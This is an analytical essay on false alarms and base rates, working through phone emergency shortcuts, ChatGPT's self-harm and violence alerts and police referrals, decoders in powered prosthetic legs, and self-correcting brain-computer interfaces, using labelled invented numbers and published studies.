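The reports from 2023 count accidental calls but not the real emergencies that reached operators through the same shortcut, so they don't give its precision. An invented example shows how low precision can be even if accidents are rare. Take 10 million phones. Suppose each owner triggers the feature by accident once in five years and needs it once in a hundred years, and that it always works when needed. The number of calls per day is then

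false calls: 10,000,000 / (5 × 365) ≈ 5,480

real calls: 10,000,000 / (100 × 365) ≈ 274

About 5% of the calls are real. If each day of each phone's use counts as one case, the false-alarm rate is one in 1,825, or 0.055%, which is lower than the email detector's 0.1%. The email detector's precision was much higher, at 91%, because what it looked for occurred in one case in 100, while a real emergency occurs in one case in 36,500.

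An owner whose phone makes one accidental call in five years has little reason to think the feature unreliable or to change its settings, but the call centre gets 20 false calls for every real one. At 20 minutes each, the false calls take up about 1,830 hours a day, or nearly 230 eight-hour shifts. For half of the calls to be real, each phone could call by accident only once in a hundred years.

Even so, the threshold formula may justify placing every call. With 20 false calls per real one, calling is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than 20 times as bad as a false call. Twenty false calls take up less than seven hours of an operator's time, which seems worth it to answer one real emergency. However, the formula treats every false call as equally harmful. When all the operators are busy, a false call also delays someone else's real one, so each further false call does more harm when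 false calls are most frequent.

### What a countdown changes

Suppose a countdown with a loud alarm leads owners to cancel 90% of accidental calls but also stops 2% of real ones, for example because an attacker hears the alarm and cancels the call. Suppose touch-and-hold stops 99% of accidental calls but also 20% of real ones, because some people in danger can't look at the screen or keep a finger on it. These percentages are invented too.

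| Safeguard | False calls per day | Real calls per day | Real calls stopped per day | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,480 | 274 | 0 | 5% |
| Countdown with alarm | 548 | 269 | 5 | 33% |
| Touch and hold | 55 | 219 | 55 | 80% |

Touch-and-hold has by far the highest precision. It prevents about 493 more false calls a day than the countdown but loses about 49 more real ones. The countdown is therefore better if a missed emergency is more than ten times as bad as a false call, which it surely is.

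Compared with no safeguard at all, the countdown prevents about 900 false calls for each real call it stops. Handling 900 false calls takes 300 hours, which reduces the time available for other callers. That is a better argument for the countdown than the amount of work alone, because many people would think 300 hours of work well worth doing to save a life, although not every missed call leads to a death.

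The alarm helps people catch pocket calls during the countdown, but it endangers someone hiding from an attacker. A silent countdown protects that person but does little to prevent accidental calls from a phone in a handbag. Touch-and-hold needs no noise. It also provides the independent confirmation that the Portland message did not, because movement that presses a side button rarely also holds a finger-sized contact on one spot of the screen for three seconds. But it prevents people from calling with the phone still in a pocket. A reader commenting on Bonggolto's article described a person in a desperate situation who secretly presses the button five times, having learned that this summons help, but doesn't know about the new step on the screen. That person would get no help and might not find out until too late.

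Letting users choose their own safeguard helps only if they choose well. Someone who expects to need a silent call can pick the silent countdown. But most people pick a setting long before any emergency, if they pick one at all, and the call centre has to handle their accidental calls.

### When silence means yes

Car crash detection doesn't require a button press. Google's Pixel phones use sensors such as the accelerometer and microphone to check for signs of a severe crash. The phone then asks whether the owner needs help, and tries to call the emergency services if it gets no reply. Calling by default makes sense here because people who are badly hurt may be unable to answer, whereas a smart speaker should wait for a clear "yes" before sending a message.

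How strongly silence suggests an emergency depends on where the phone is. If 80% of badly injured people but only 10% of unhurt drivers fail to answer, silence multiplies the odds of a real emergency by eight. On a roller coaster, perhaps 70% of unhurt riders miss the question because of the noise and movement, so silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Sudden forces that resemble a crash tend to occur where people don't notice their phones. Silicon UK reports that Apple's version of the feature, for iPhones and Apple Watches, led to a wave of false emergency calls from ski slopes and roller coasters.

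### Chatbots that alert someone else

A person who deliberately presses a phone's power button five times wants help, but a chatbot user who writes about killing themselves or someone else may instead want comfort, information or a plot for a story, and may object strongly to an alert. For a chatbot, the intent signal is the text of the conversation, which the decoder checks for an intent to do harm. In a false activation, the company alerts someone about a user who had no such intent.

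In a series of posts, OpenAI has said that it alerts someone close to the user about possible self-harm. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that when the automated system detects potential self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and said it preferred that to staying silent.

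OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate one person whom OpenAI may alert to a serious concern about self-harm. That person must accept an invitation within a week. If the automated system later detects such a concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason for the concern and includes none of the user's chat.

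Like the phone's alarm, the warning gives the user a chance to get in touch first. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that no conversation goes to human review for this purpose unless the user has seen the warning. The sample alert on the same page tells the recipient that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises recipients to check in, listen, ask plainly about suicide if they are worried, and call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. The alert therefore prompts someone who knows the user, and can judge the answer, to ask them another question.

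In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers whose lives were in imminent danger and whose parents it could not reach.

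OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes in more detail how cases reach the police. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the conversation in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

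This arrangement roughly follows the principle of weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of failing to act. An unnecessary message from a friend does little harm, so it makes sense to prompt one even when the probability of danger is fairly low. An unnecessary police visit can do great harm, so a referral to the police needs a much higher probability of danger or a much graver threat. An alert to a parent falls between the two, and can do harm if the parent is the cause of the distress.

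### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to DW, the victims were the killer's mother and stepbrother, plus five children and a teacher at a local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that the company's automated system had flagged the account and about a dozen employees had reviewed the posts. They decided not to tell the police.

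O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral. The automated detector had therefore worked, and the failure came when people applied a strict rule to what it had found. The detector for repeat offenders did fail, and OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after the authorities had released the killer's name.

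OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify, and mental health and behavioural experts helped assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. After the shooting, the company promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

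In June 2025, the reviewers had to decide without knowing which of the people who wrote such things would go on to kill, though the case for a referral looks overwhelming in hindsight. A new rule should be judged by how many other accounts reviewers would also refer to the police under it. Suppose that in some period reviewers see 10,000 flagged cases, and that 50 of these users will attack someone unless the police step in. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 80% of the 50 and, by mistake, 2% of the rest, which makes 40 correct referrals and 199 wrong ones. Under a looser rule, they refer 90% of the 50 and 5% of the rest, which makes 45 correct referrals and about 498 wrong ones.

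With these invented numbers, the looser rule catches five more attackers but also makes about 300 more wrong referrals, or 60 for each additional attacker. It is worth adopting if missing an attacker is more than 60 times as bad as making a wrong referral. If the police prevent only half the attacks they hear about, that threshold rises to 120. Almost anyone would accept either ratio for a school shooting, though probably nobody would for a threatened punch.

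When real attackers are rare, even careful human reviewers can refer more harmless users than attackers. In the example, the strict reviewers correctly clear 98% of the harmless users, but only 17% of their referrals concern real attackers. Reviewers also see the same text as the classifier. They can recognize a film script or a joke that the classifier missed, but they lack any context the user left out.

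### The costs of a false alert

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many referrals involved threats against specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

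Rijo describes one of these, involving a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He is accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, on condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man lost nearly two months of freedom because of a misread conversation. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because the meaning of a user's message can depend on what the chatbot had just written.

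The rarity of referrals does not show what share of them are right, which the police and the people they visit need to know. The Australian Psychological Society puts ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025 at more than 800 million. On that figure, 200 referrals a quarter is about one for every four million users. The false-alarm rate per user would be tiny whether all of the referrals were wrong or none were.

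Alerts can also change what people write. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes the angry reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 post. Anger online doesn't show how many people stopped confiding in the chatbot, but the effect would matter even if it were small. Someone who no longer mentions suicidal thoughts won't trigger an alert, but also won't get ChatGPT's suggestion to call a crisis line, which it offers without involving anyone else. Alerts could increase the number of missed cases, and the detector's measured miss rate would not include these cases, because the users never write the text it is meant to detect.

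Alerting a contact the user has chosen should deter fewer people than a police referral, because those who dislike the idea don't have to name one. But the feature doesn't protect people who never name a contact, and they may well include some of the most isolated users.

### How many users mean it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, some of them in the first group, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the figures.

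A short calculation shows how large the change could be. Suppose the 0.15% is simply the share of users whom a detector flags. Call that share q. With b as the true base rate, m as the miss rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the flags consist of correct and false ones, so q = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f. Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

If the detector misses 10% of the users it should find and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the true rate is about 0.056%, or roughly 450,000 people, and two-thirds of the flags are false. If it misses half of the users it should find but raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the published figure even if no user were suicidal. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but its post doesn't give the detector's miss rate or false-alarm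 rate. OpenAI says only, in a footnote, that to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives", and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

The post contains many percentages that could be mistaken for the detector's error rates. For example, it reports that the new GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, and that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Both figures concern the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether anyone correctly judged the user's intent. The October 2026 announcement has similar gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it introduces automatic endings for chats in which a user fixates on violence, but does not define the warning signs or report how many accounts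 the company has banned. It also gives no error rate for the system that guesses which users are under 18, although that guess determines which limits apply.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country. It could easily include the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. For alerts to parents and trusted contacts, OpenAI could ask the recipients afterwards whether there had been cause for concern. Their answers would give a rough estimate of how many alerts were warranted, though a parent who saw no cause for concern may be mistaken.

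Even complete records would not always show whether a person intended to kill themselves or someone else. Such an intent can be brief, half-formed or hidden, and a person may describe a plan without meaning to carry it out. If the police visit a man who wrote about an attack and no attack follows, it is still unclear whether the visit prevented it or he was never going to do it.

The miss rate is even harder to measure, because reviewers have to look for intent in conversations the detector did not flag. If the detector misses half of the users with signs of suicidal planning, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain about 15 of them. If one user in a million intends to kill someone, reviewers who read the private conversations of a million unflagged users would probably find one case or none.

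## Powered prosthetic legs that misread the next step

A powered prosthetic leg has a motor at the knee, the ankle or both, so it can help lift its wearer up a stair instead of only bending and bracing. To do this, it has to predict whether the next step will be on level ground, a ramp or a staircase. The wearer's intention becomes obvious within a second or so, which makes errors easy to count, whereas a chatbot user's intentions may never become clear. Researchers can also cause errors on purpose to see what happens to the wearer.

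### How the leg chooses a mode

Most powered legs have a two-layer controller, which *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* (Zhang, Liu and Huang, 2015) describes for a motorized knee. The upper layer, the decoder, picks a *locomotion mode*, such as level walking, ramp ascent or stair descent. It may use the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining limb, mechanical measurements such as the load on the leg and the angle of the knee, or both. The lower layer tracks the phases of the stride, from the moment the foot lands to the end of its swing, and sets how the joint behaves in each phase.

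In each phase, the motor imitates a spring and a damper. The torque at the joint is

τ = −K(θ − θ₀) − Bω

where θ is the angle of the joint, ω is how fast it is turning, θ₀ is the angle at which the spring is at rest, K is the stiffness and B the damping. The mode determines K, B and θ₀, so a wrong mode gives the wearer the wrong spring.

*A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the resting angle of the knee's spring. When the wearer steps down the steepest stairs, the controller at first sets this angle to 99% of the knee's current bend. If the knee is bent by 20 degrees, the spring is only 0.2 degrees from rest and hardly resists, so the knee folds and the damper slows the descent. If the resting angle were fixed at 10 degrees, the spring would be 10 degrees from rest and would push 50 times as hard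 to straighten the knee. A yielding knee is useful on stairs, but on a level floor it would give way under someone who expected support.

### Half a second to decide

Sullivan, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Enables Walking, Stairs, Transitions*, found that three wearers' prosthetic feet stayed off the ground for 0.61 seconds per stride at a slow walk and 0.49 seconds at a brisk one. The knee has to start bending near the beginning of that time to clear the edge of a stair. A wearer balancing on the other leg can't hear, understand and answer a question about the next step in half a second.

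The wearer can choose the mode without being asked, but this has its own drawbacks. Lang, Laubscher and colleagues (2025), in *Vibrotactile Haptic and Gesture Feedback in a Smartwatch*, had a man with an above-knee amputation select each mode by swiping on a watch. He walked 15 laps of a circuit with a ramp, a staircase and two stools, and never swiped to the wrong mode in 360 changes. However, before climbing the stairs he had to pause with the prosthetic leg hovering over the first step while he swiped. The watch also vibrated in a different pattern for each mode. He could easily tell the patterns apart beforehand, but noticed them less while walking.

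The watch also lets the wearer restore the previous mode with a flick of the wrist within three seconds, though Lang and colleagues had not yet tested this undo. Three seconds is about two strides, so the undo could correct the steps after an error but would come too late to prevent a stumble on the first.

A stumble is dangerous for someone with an above-knee amputation. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers made users of passive legs stumble in a laboratory, 54% of the stumbles ended in a fall. Able-bodied people didn't fall once in 190 similar stumbles, although they were walking faster. This risk helps explain why many commercial legs still rely on the user to switch modes manually. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* attributes this reliance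 to a preference for unambiguous mode changes over seamless ones.

### Errors made on purpose

Zhang, Liu and Huang had earlier programmed a powered knee to enter the wrong mode while people walked on it. They tested five able-bodied people and two with above-knee amputations, using four types of error that varied in duration and in when they occurred during the stride. The team monitored each person's balance and asked how stable they felt. According to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014), the wearers noticed errors more when they lasted longer or happened with weight on the leg, and did not notice some of the brief or unweighted ones at all.

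The worst errors also greatly changed the *mechanical work* done at the knee (torque times rotation speed, added up over time). The researchers called errors that threatened safe and confident walking *critical errors*, and proposed that engineers judge decoders by how many critical errors they make.

Their next experiment tested correct switches made at the wrong time. The participants, again five able-bodied people and two with amputations, walked between level ground and an 8-degree ramp. An experimenter's program switched the mode at one of ten points spread over the strides just before and after the prosthetic foot reached the new surface. Each person made 120 transitions in a safety harness.

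Zhang and colleagues found a safe window for switching that lasted about four phases, not the single correct moment they had previously assumed. For the able-bodied participants, it ran from the end of the last step on the old surface, through the swing, to the landing on the new one. Switching earlier or later made some people unsteady, though everyone completed every transition without stopping. The participants' own reports were more sensitive than the motion-capture measurements. Every switch that pushed the body's rotation outside its normal range also felt unstable, but some switches felt unstable even though the rotation stayed within that range.

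At the knee, whether a change in mechanical work was tolerable depended heavily on when it occurred. When the leg switched too late from walking to climbing the ramp, a change of only 0.007 joules per kilogram of body weight was outside the tolerable range if it came while the prosthetic leg alone supported the body. A change 13 times as large was within the range if it came while the leg was swinging forward.

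In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested seven people, all with above-knee amputations. During each eight-metre walk, they disturbed the prosthetic knee for 200 milliseconds in one stride while the foot was on the ground. To create the disturbance, they took the difference between the wearer's settings for level ground and for ramps, scaled it up or down, and added it to the level-ground settings. Each person experienced about 168 disturbances and rated each one at the end of the walk.

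| Effect on walking | Number of faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None noticed | 205 | 18% |
| Small: noticed, but still stable | 361 | 32% |
| Medium: unstable, but recoverable | 350 | 31% |
| Large: very unstable, difficult to recover | 202 | 18% |

These shares do not predict how often a fault in daily life would be harmful, because the researchers chose how strong the faults were. In preliminary trials, they picked settings for each person so that a third of the faults would feel small or unnoticeable, a third medium and a third large. In the main experiment, half felt small or unnoticeable. The same settings could feel different to the same person on different walks, perhaps because participants kept trying new ways to recover. Ratings also differed widely between people, with one person rating 43 faults as large and another only 12. The participants knew that faults were coming and wore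 a harness, so someone taken by surprise on a pavement may well do worse.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

*Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* lists published accuracies of 75% to 99% for decoders that use muscle signals. Sullivan and colleagues put the best-trained models at 98% and argue that this is too low for people who take thousands of steps a day. A 98% accurate decoder makes 40 errors in 2,000 steps. The injection experiments suggest that many of these errors might go unnoticed, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many. A decoder that always chooses level walking would also be 98% accurate for someone who takes 98% of their steps on level ground, even though it would get every staircase wrong.

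Powered prosthetic legs most often confuse ramps with level ground, which is usually a mild error because the two walking modes are similar. Confusing level walking with stair descent is much more dangerous. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* explains that errors at transitions, such as the top of a staircase, are more likely to cause injury than errors during steady walking. Transition errors are also more frequent, but the wearer has less reason to expect an error during steady walking.

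An invented example compares two decoders over 10,000 steps. Decoder A is 98% accurate and decoder B is 95% accurate.

| Error | Chance of a stumble | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground read as a ramp for 0.1 seconds, foot in the air | 0.1% | 120 | 478 |
| Level ground read as a ramp for 0.3 seconds, weight on the leg | 5% | 60 | 20 |
| Stair descent read as level ground as the foot lands | 30% | 20 | 2 |
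| All errors | | 200 | 500 |
| Expected stumbles | | 9.1 | 2.1 |

Decoder B makes two and a half times as many errors as decoder A but causes fewer than a quarter as many stumbles. Two-thirds of A's stumbles come from its 20 errors on stairs, so removing all 120 of its harmless errors would raise its accuracy to 99.2% but barely improve its safety.

The decoder can use the same weights when it chooses a mode. Suppose it gives level walking a probability of 70% and stair descent 30%, and that mistaking stairs for level ground causes 10 units of harm while the reverse mistake causes 3. Choosing level walking has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, and choosing stair descent has an expected harm of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units, so stair descent is the safer choice even though it is less likely.

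The weights are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues propose the change in mechanical work as a general test that doesn't require people to walk through every possible error. But they had no data on stairs, where they expect mistimed switches to be more serious. Their prototype knee couldn't bend far enough to climb stairs naturally. Rare errors also take a lot of walking to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a decoder makes at most two critical errors in 10,000 steps takes about 15,000 steps without a critical error, including enough steps on stairs.

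### Waiting for a safe moment

The window that Zhang and colleagues found suggests a simple safeguard, in which the lower layer of the controller could block mode changes during the phases when they would upset the wearer's balance. If the decoder wrongly detected a ramp in the middle of a step, the leg would keep its current mode, and the false detection might be gone by the time a switch was allowed. The researchers did not test this rule. Their experiment shows only when a correct switch is safe, and a false one can still do harm later in the stride.

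Waiting also gives the decoder more evidence. Simon and colleagues delayed each decision about a transition by 90 milliseconds and reported an error rate below 0.5%. That delay takes up nearly a fifth of a brisk swing. It seems acceptable on a ramp, where the safe window includes the whole swing, but less so on stairs, where the knee has to bend early to avoid catching the step.

### What a leg can do when the decoder is unsure

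When a powered leg is unsure of its wearer's next step, one option is to stay in the current mode. It can't switch itself off, because the wearer may be standing on it. If the current mode is wrong, the error is usually mild on a gentle ramp but may be serious on stairs. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which switching modes late at the start of a staircase substantially disturbed the wearer's balance.

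Another option is to fall back on behaviour the wearer already knows. *A new approach to a powered knee prosthesis* (Culver et al.) describes a knee that behaves like a passive one by default and adds power only where appropriate. In experiments, its passive behaviour was essentially the same as that of a conventional microprocessor-controlled knee, and it could also help the wearer climb stairs, walk slowly and stand up. With this design, a missed command leaves the wearer with an ordinary passive knee, which is a reasonable fallback for most steps. However, the falls reported by King and colleagues happened on passive legs, which can't add power to help the wearer recover. A false activation is also still a problem, because it adds power the wearer did not want.

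People with prosthetic legs have their own ways to reduce the uncertainty. *Controlling Powered Prosthesis Joint Impedance Over Continuous Stance Transitions* describes how they always start a staircase with a particular leg, or pause at the top or bottom. These habits make transitions safer but slower.

### Doing without modes

Engineers can also remove the choices that decoders most often get wrong. The leg in *Effects of a Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis on Intact Joint Biomechanics* has four modes: sitting and standing, walking, stair ascent, and stair descent. Its walking mode adapts continuously to the slope, so there is no separate ramp mode to confuse with level walking. A decoder would still have to choose between walking and stairs, where mistakes are more dangerous.

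Kim and colleagues removed that choice too, with a controller that treats a staircase as a steep slope and computes the joint settings as a smooth function of the angle, from 35 degrees downhill to 35 degrees uphill. Ten people with above-knee amputations used it on level ground, ramps and stairs. Most also tried a 13-degree ramp or 15-degree stairs, neither of which was in the controller's data, and the leg moved smoothly on both. The knee followed the intended pattern closely, but the ankle's peak torque reached only 75% of its target uphill and 56% downhill. One reason is that the controller used a single rule for every surface and sometimes started the last part of the step before the ankle had bent far enough.

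The researchers gave the controller the correct slope, so the experiment did not test recognition. In use, the leg would have to estimate the slope. An estimate that is two degrees off should change the settings only slightly, whereas a classifier near the boundary between two modes can jump from one to the other. But mistaking a 30-degree descent for level ground would still be a large error, even if the settings vary smoothly with slope.

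The controller built by Sullivan and colleagues distinguishes only whether the foot is on the ground, and needs neither a mode nor an estimate of the slope. During contact, the knee's lifting torque depends on how far the knee was bent when the foot landed. Someone stepping onto a stair lands with a bent knee and gets a strong lift, while someone on level ground lands with a nearly straight knee and gets very little. As the leg swings, the knee can follow the thigh's movement, so raising the thigh bends the knee enough to clear a step. The wearer's posture is still a signal of intent, but it directly controls the amount of help. A misreading would mean too much or too little help. For instance, someone who landed on level ground with an unusually bent knee would get too much lift.

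Three people with above-knee amputations used this leg to walk at different speeds, cross rough ground, climb stairs, sit and stand. One of them also walked from a car through a campus shop, on a course he had practised three times. He took about 130 strides and switched activities nine times in just over three minutes, without tripping or any unexpected movement of the leg.

This demonstrates that the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method is safer than a classifier. By the rule of three, 130 strides without a trip are consistent with a trip rate of up to about 2.3% per stride. A classifier with 98% accuracy would have a 7% chance of making no errors over that many strides, and a much higher chance of causing no trips.

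*Adaptive estimation of continuous gait phase based on capacitive sensors* argues that errors in a continuous estimate of the wearer's position in the stride matter little if they are small or occur during the swing, and more if they are large or occur while the foot is on the ground. Researchers could test this by repeating the injection experiments on a continuous controller. They could give Kim and colleagues' leg a slope estimate that is wrong by 2, 10 or 30 degrees at different points in the stride, and ask the wearers which errors they noticed.

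## A brain interface that undoes its own mistakes

A brain-computer interface uses a decoder to turn a person's brain activity into commands for a machine, usually because the person can't easily move or speak. The decoder makes mistakes, but the person's brain activity may reveal them. When people see a cursor or a robot do something they didn't intend, their brains respond within a fraction of a second. If a second decoder detects this response, the system can reverse the action without waiting for another command.

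### Why an undo command isn't enough

*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* explains why giving the user an undo command instead works badly for interfaces that people control by imagining movements. Such an interface can distinguish only a few imagined movements, so reserving one for "undo" leaves fewer for other commands, and adding another makes the decoder less accurate. A separate button is no use to someone who can't press it. A backspace option on the screen avoids these problems, but the user has to select it through the same unreliable decoder.

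In a simple model of typing, the decoder gets each selection right with probability a, whether the user wants a letter or the backspace. A right selection moves the text one step closer to what the user wants, and a wrong one moves it one step further away. The average progress per selection is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so each correct letter takes about 1/(2a − 1) selections. That is 1.25 selections at 90% accuracy, 2 at 75% and 5 at 60%. At 50%, the user makes no progress on average.

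### The brain's response to an error

An *error-related potential* is electrical brain activity that follows when a person notices an error. Researchers can record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, reports that a decoder can reliably detect the response to a single error, without averaging over many. A system can then stop the wrong command before it finishes, reverse its outcome, or recalibrate the decoder that issued the command to make the mistake less likely to recur.

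The response also occurs when someone else, or a machine, makes the error. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues found in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (2023) that it reflects both the size of the error and how well the person can perceive it. Small errors should therefore be harder for a decoder to detect than large ones, and an error that nobody notices may produce no response. For example, if a phone in a handbag calls the emergency services without its owner noticing, a brain decoder would have no error response to detect.

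Part of the response to an error begins deep in the brain. *Direct Recordings from Human Anterior Insula Reveal its Leading Role* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients as they did a task that sometimes required them to hold back a movement. Errors changed the activity of the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the brain's outer surface, and the insula then immediately influenced the prefrontal cortex.

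Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán did much of the early work on detecting these responses with EEG. In one set of experiments, their classifier recognized 81.8% of correct trials and 76.2% of wrong ones. Later, a system from MIT and Boston University used the same kind of EEG signal to detect when a person noticed a robot making a mistake, so that the robot could change its choice (Robohub, 2017).

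Implanted electrodes record much clearer signals than EEG, but surgeons place them where they are useful for controlling movement, and nobody knew whether those areas also registered the interface's errors. Even-Chen and colleagues studied this question in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors* (2017), with the aim of correcting errors automatically. Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues then studied automatic correction in people in *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2018). *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) found error signals in the area that controls speech. The researchers used these signals to detect, with up to 86% accuracy, when a speech prosthesis, which turns attempted speech into text, had made a mistake.

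### The racing game

In November 2026, Paul Weger and colleagues published *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* in *Nature Communications*. They recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. They found that when the interface failed to follow a person's intention, high-frequency activity appeared in the anterior insula and spread to the prefrontal cortex. The interface used this activity to undo its errors in real time, so users had to intervene less often.

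The newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026) describes the experiment in *When a brain interface should undo a command*. Ten people took part while doctors monitored their epilepsy, which drugs had failed to control. They made grasping movements, and the interface decoded the accompanying brain activity to steer a car in a simple racing game. The researchers labelled each lane change as intended or unwanted, then trained classifiers to distinguish the two using the brain activity that followed each change.

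In an offline analysis of recorded data, the best result was 93% accuracy, from the anterior insula. This was the highest of the results across several brain regions and times, so it probably overstates what a working detector would achieve. For live correction, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each participant on the first second after a lane change and shifted its threshold to reduce false alarms. For the two people who played with live correction, the classifiers caught about 75% of wrong lane changes and flagged about 5% of correct ones. Whenever a classifier detected an error, the system returned the car to its original lane.

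The two players' pooled results improved, but not equally for each person. Two people are too few to show how well the method would work for others. The participants could move their hands, so the study did not test the method in people with paralysis, who would have to attempt or imagine the movement. It also did not test an everyday device such as a speller or a wheelchair. Doctors had chosen the electrode sites to study each patient's seizures, and someone who needed an interface for daily life might have electrodes elsewhere.

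The study also left out missed commands, because the researchers couldn't reliably determine when one had occurred. If a person tries to change lanes and the car stays in its lane, nothing on the screen shows when the error happened, and there is no action to undo. Automatic undo can correct false activations and remove the wrong action after a substitution, but it doesn't help with missed commands.

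### When the checker makes more errors than it fixes

BCI, Decoded works out when such a checker improves an interface, using a simplified model in which every action is either right or wrong and reversing it swaps the two. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong before any correction. Let t be the share of wrong actions that the checker catches, which is one minus its miss rate, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of right actions it flags. After correction, the wrong actions consist of the errors it missed and the right actions it reversed:

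remaining error = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

Suppose t = 75% and f = 5%, close to the figures from the racing game. If the interface gets 10% of its actions wrong, it makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 actions. The checker fixes 750 of them but reverses 450 of the 9,000 correct actions, which leaves 700 errors, or 7%. If the interface gets only 1% wrong, the checker fixes 75 of the 100 errors but reverses 495 of the 9,900 correct actions. That leaves 520 errors, so the checker raises the error rate from 1% to 5.2%.

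Correction helps when the remaining error is less than p. Subtracting p(1 − t) from both sides leaves (1 − p)f < pt, which rearranges to

p > f / (t + f)

With these rates, the break-even point is 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%, where exactly half of the checker's flags are right. Its precision is 62.5% when 10% of actions are wrong, but only 13% when 1% are wrong. This is another case of the base-rate problem, with the interface's own error as the event to detect.

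The same formula can compare detectors whose accuracy is reported in different ways. The calculation assumes that the two single accuracy figures, 86% and 93%, apply equally to right and wrong actions.

| Detector | t | f | Break-even error rate | 30% error becomes | 10% becomes | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrez and Millán, EEG | 76.2% | 18.2% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 18.8% | 18.3% |
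| Speech prosthesis, best accuracy | 86% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Anterior insula, best offline accuracy | 93% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Racing game, live correction | 75% | 5% | 6.25% | 11% | 7% | 5.2% |

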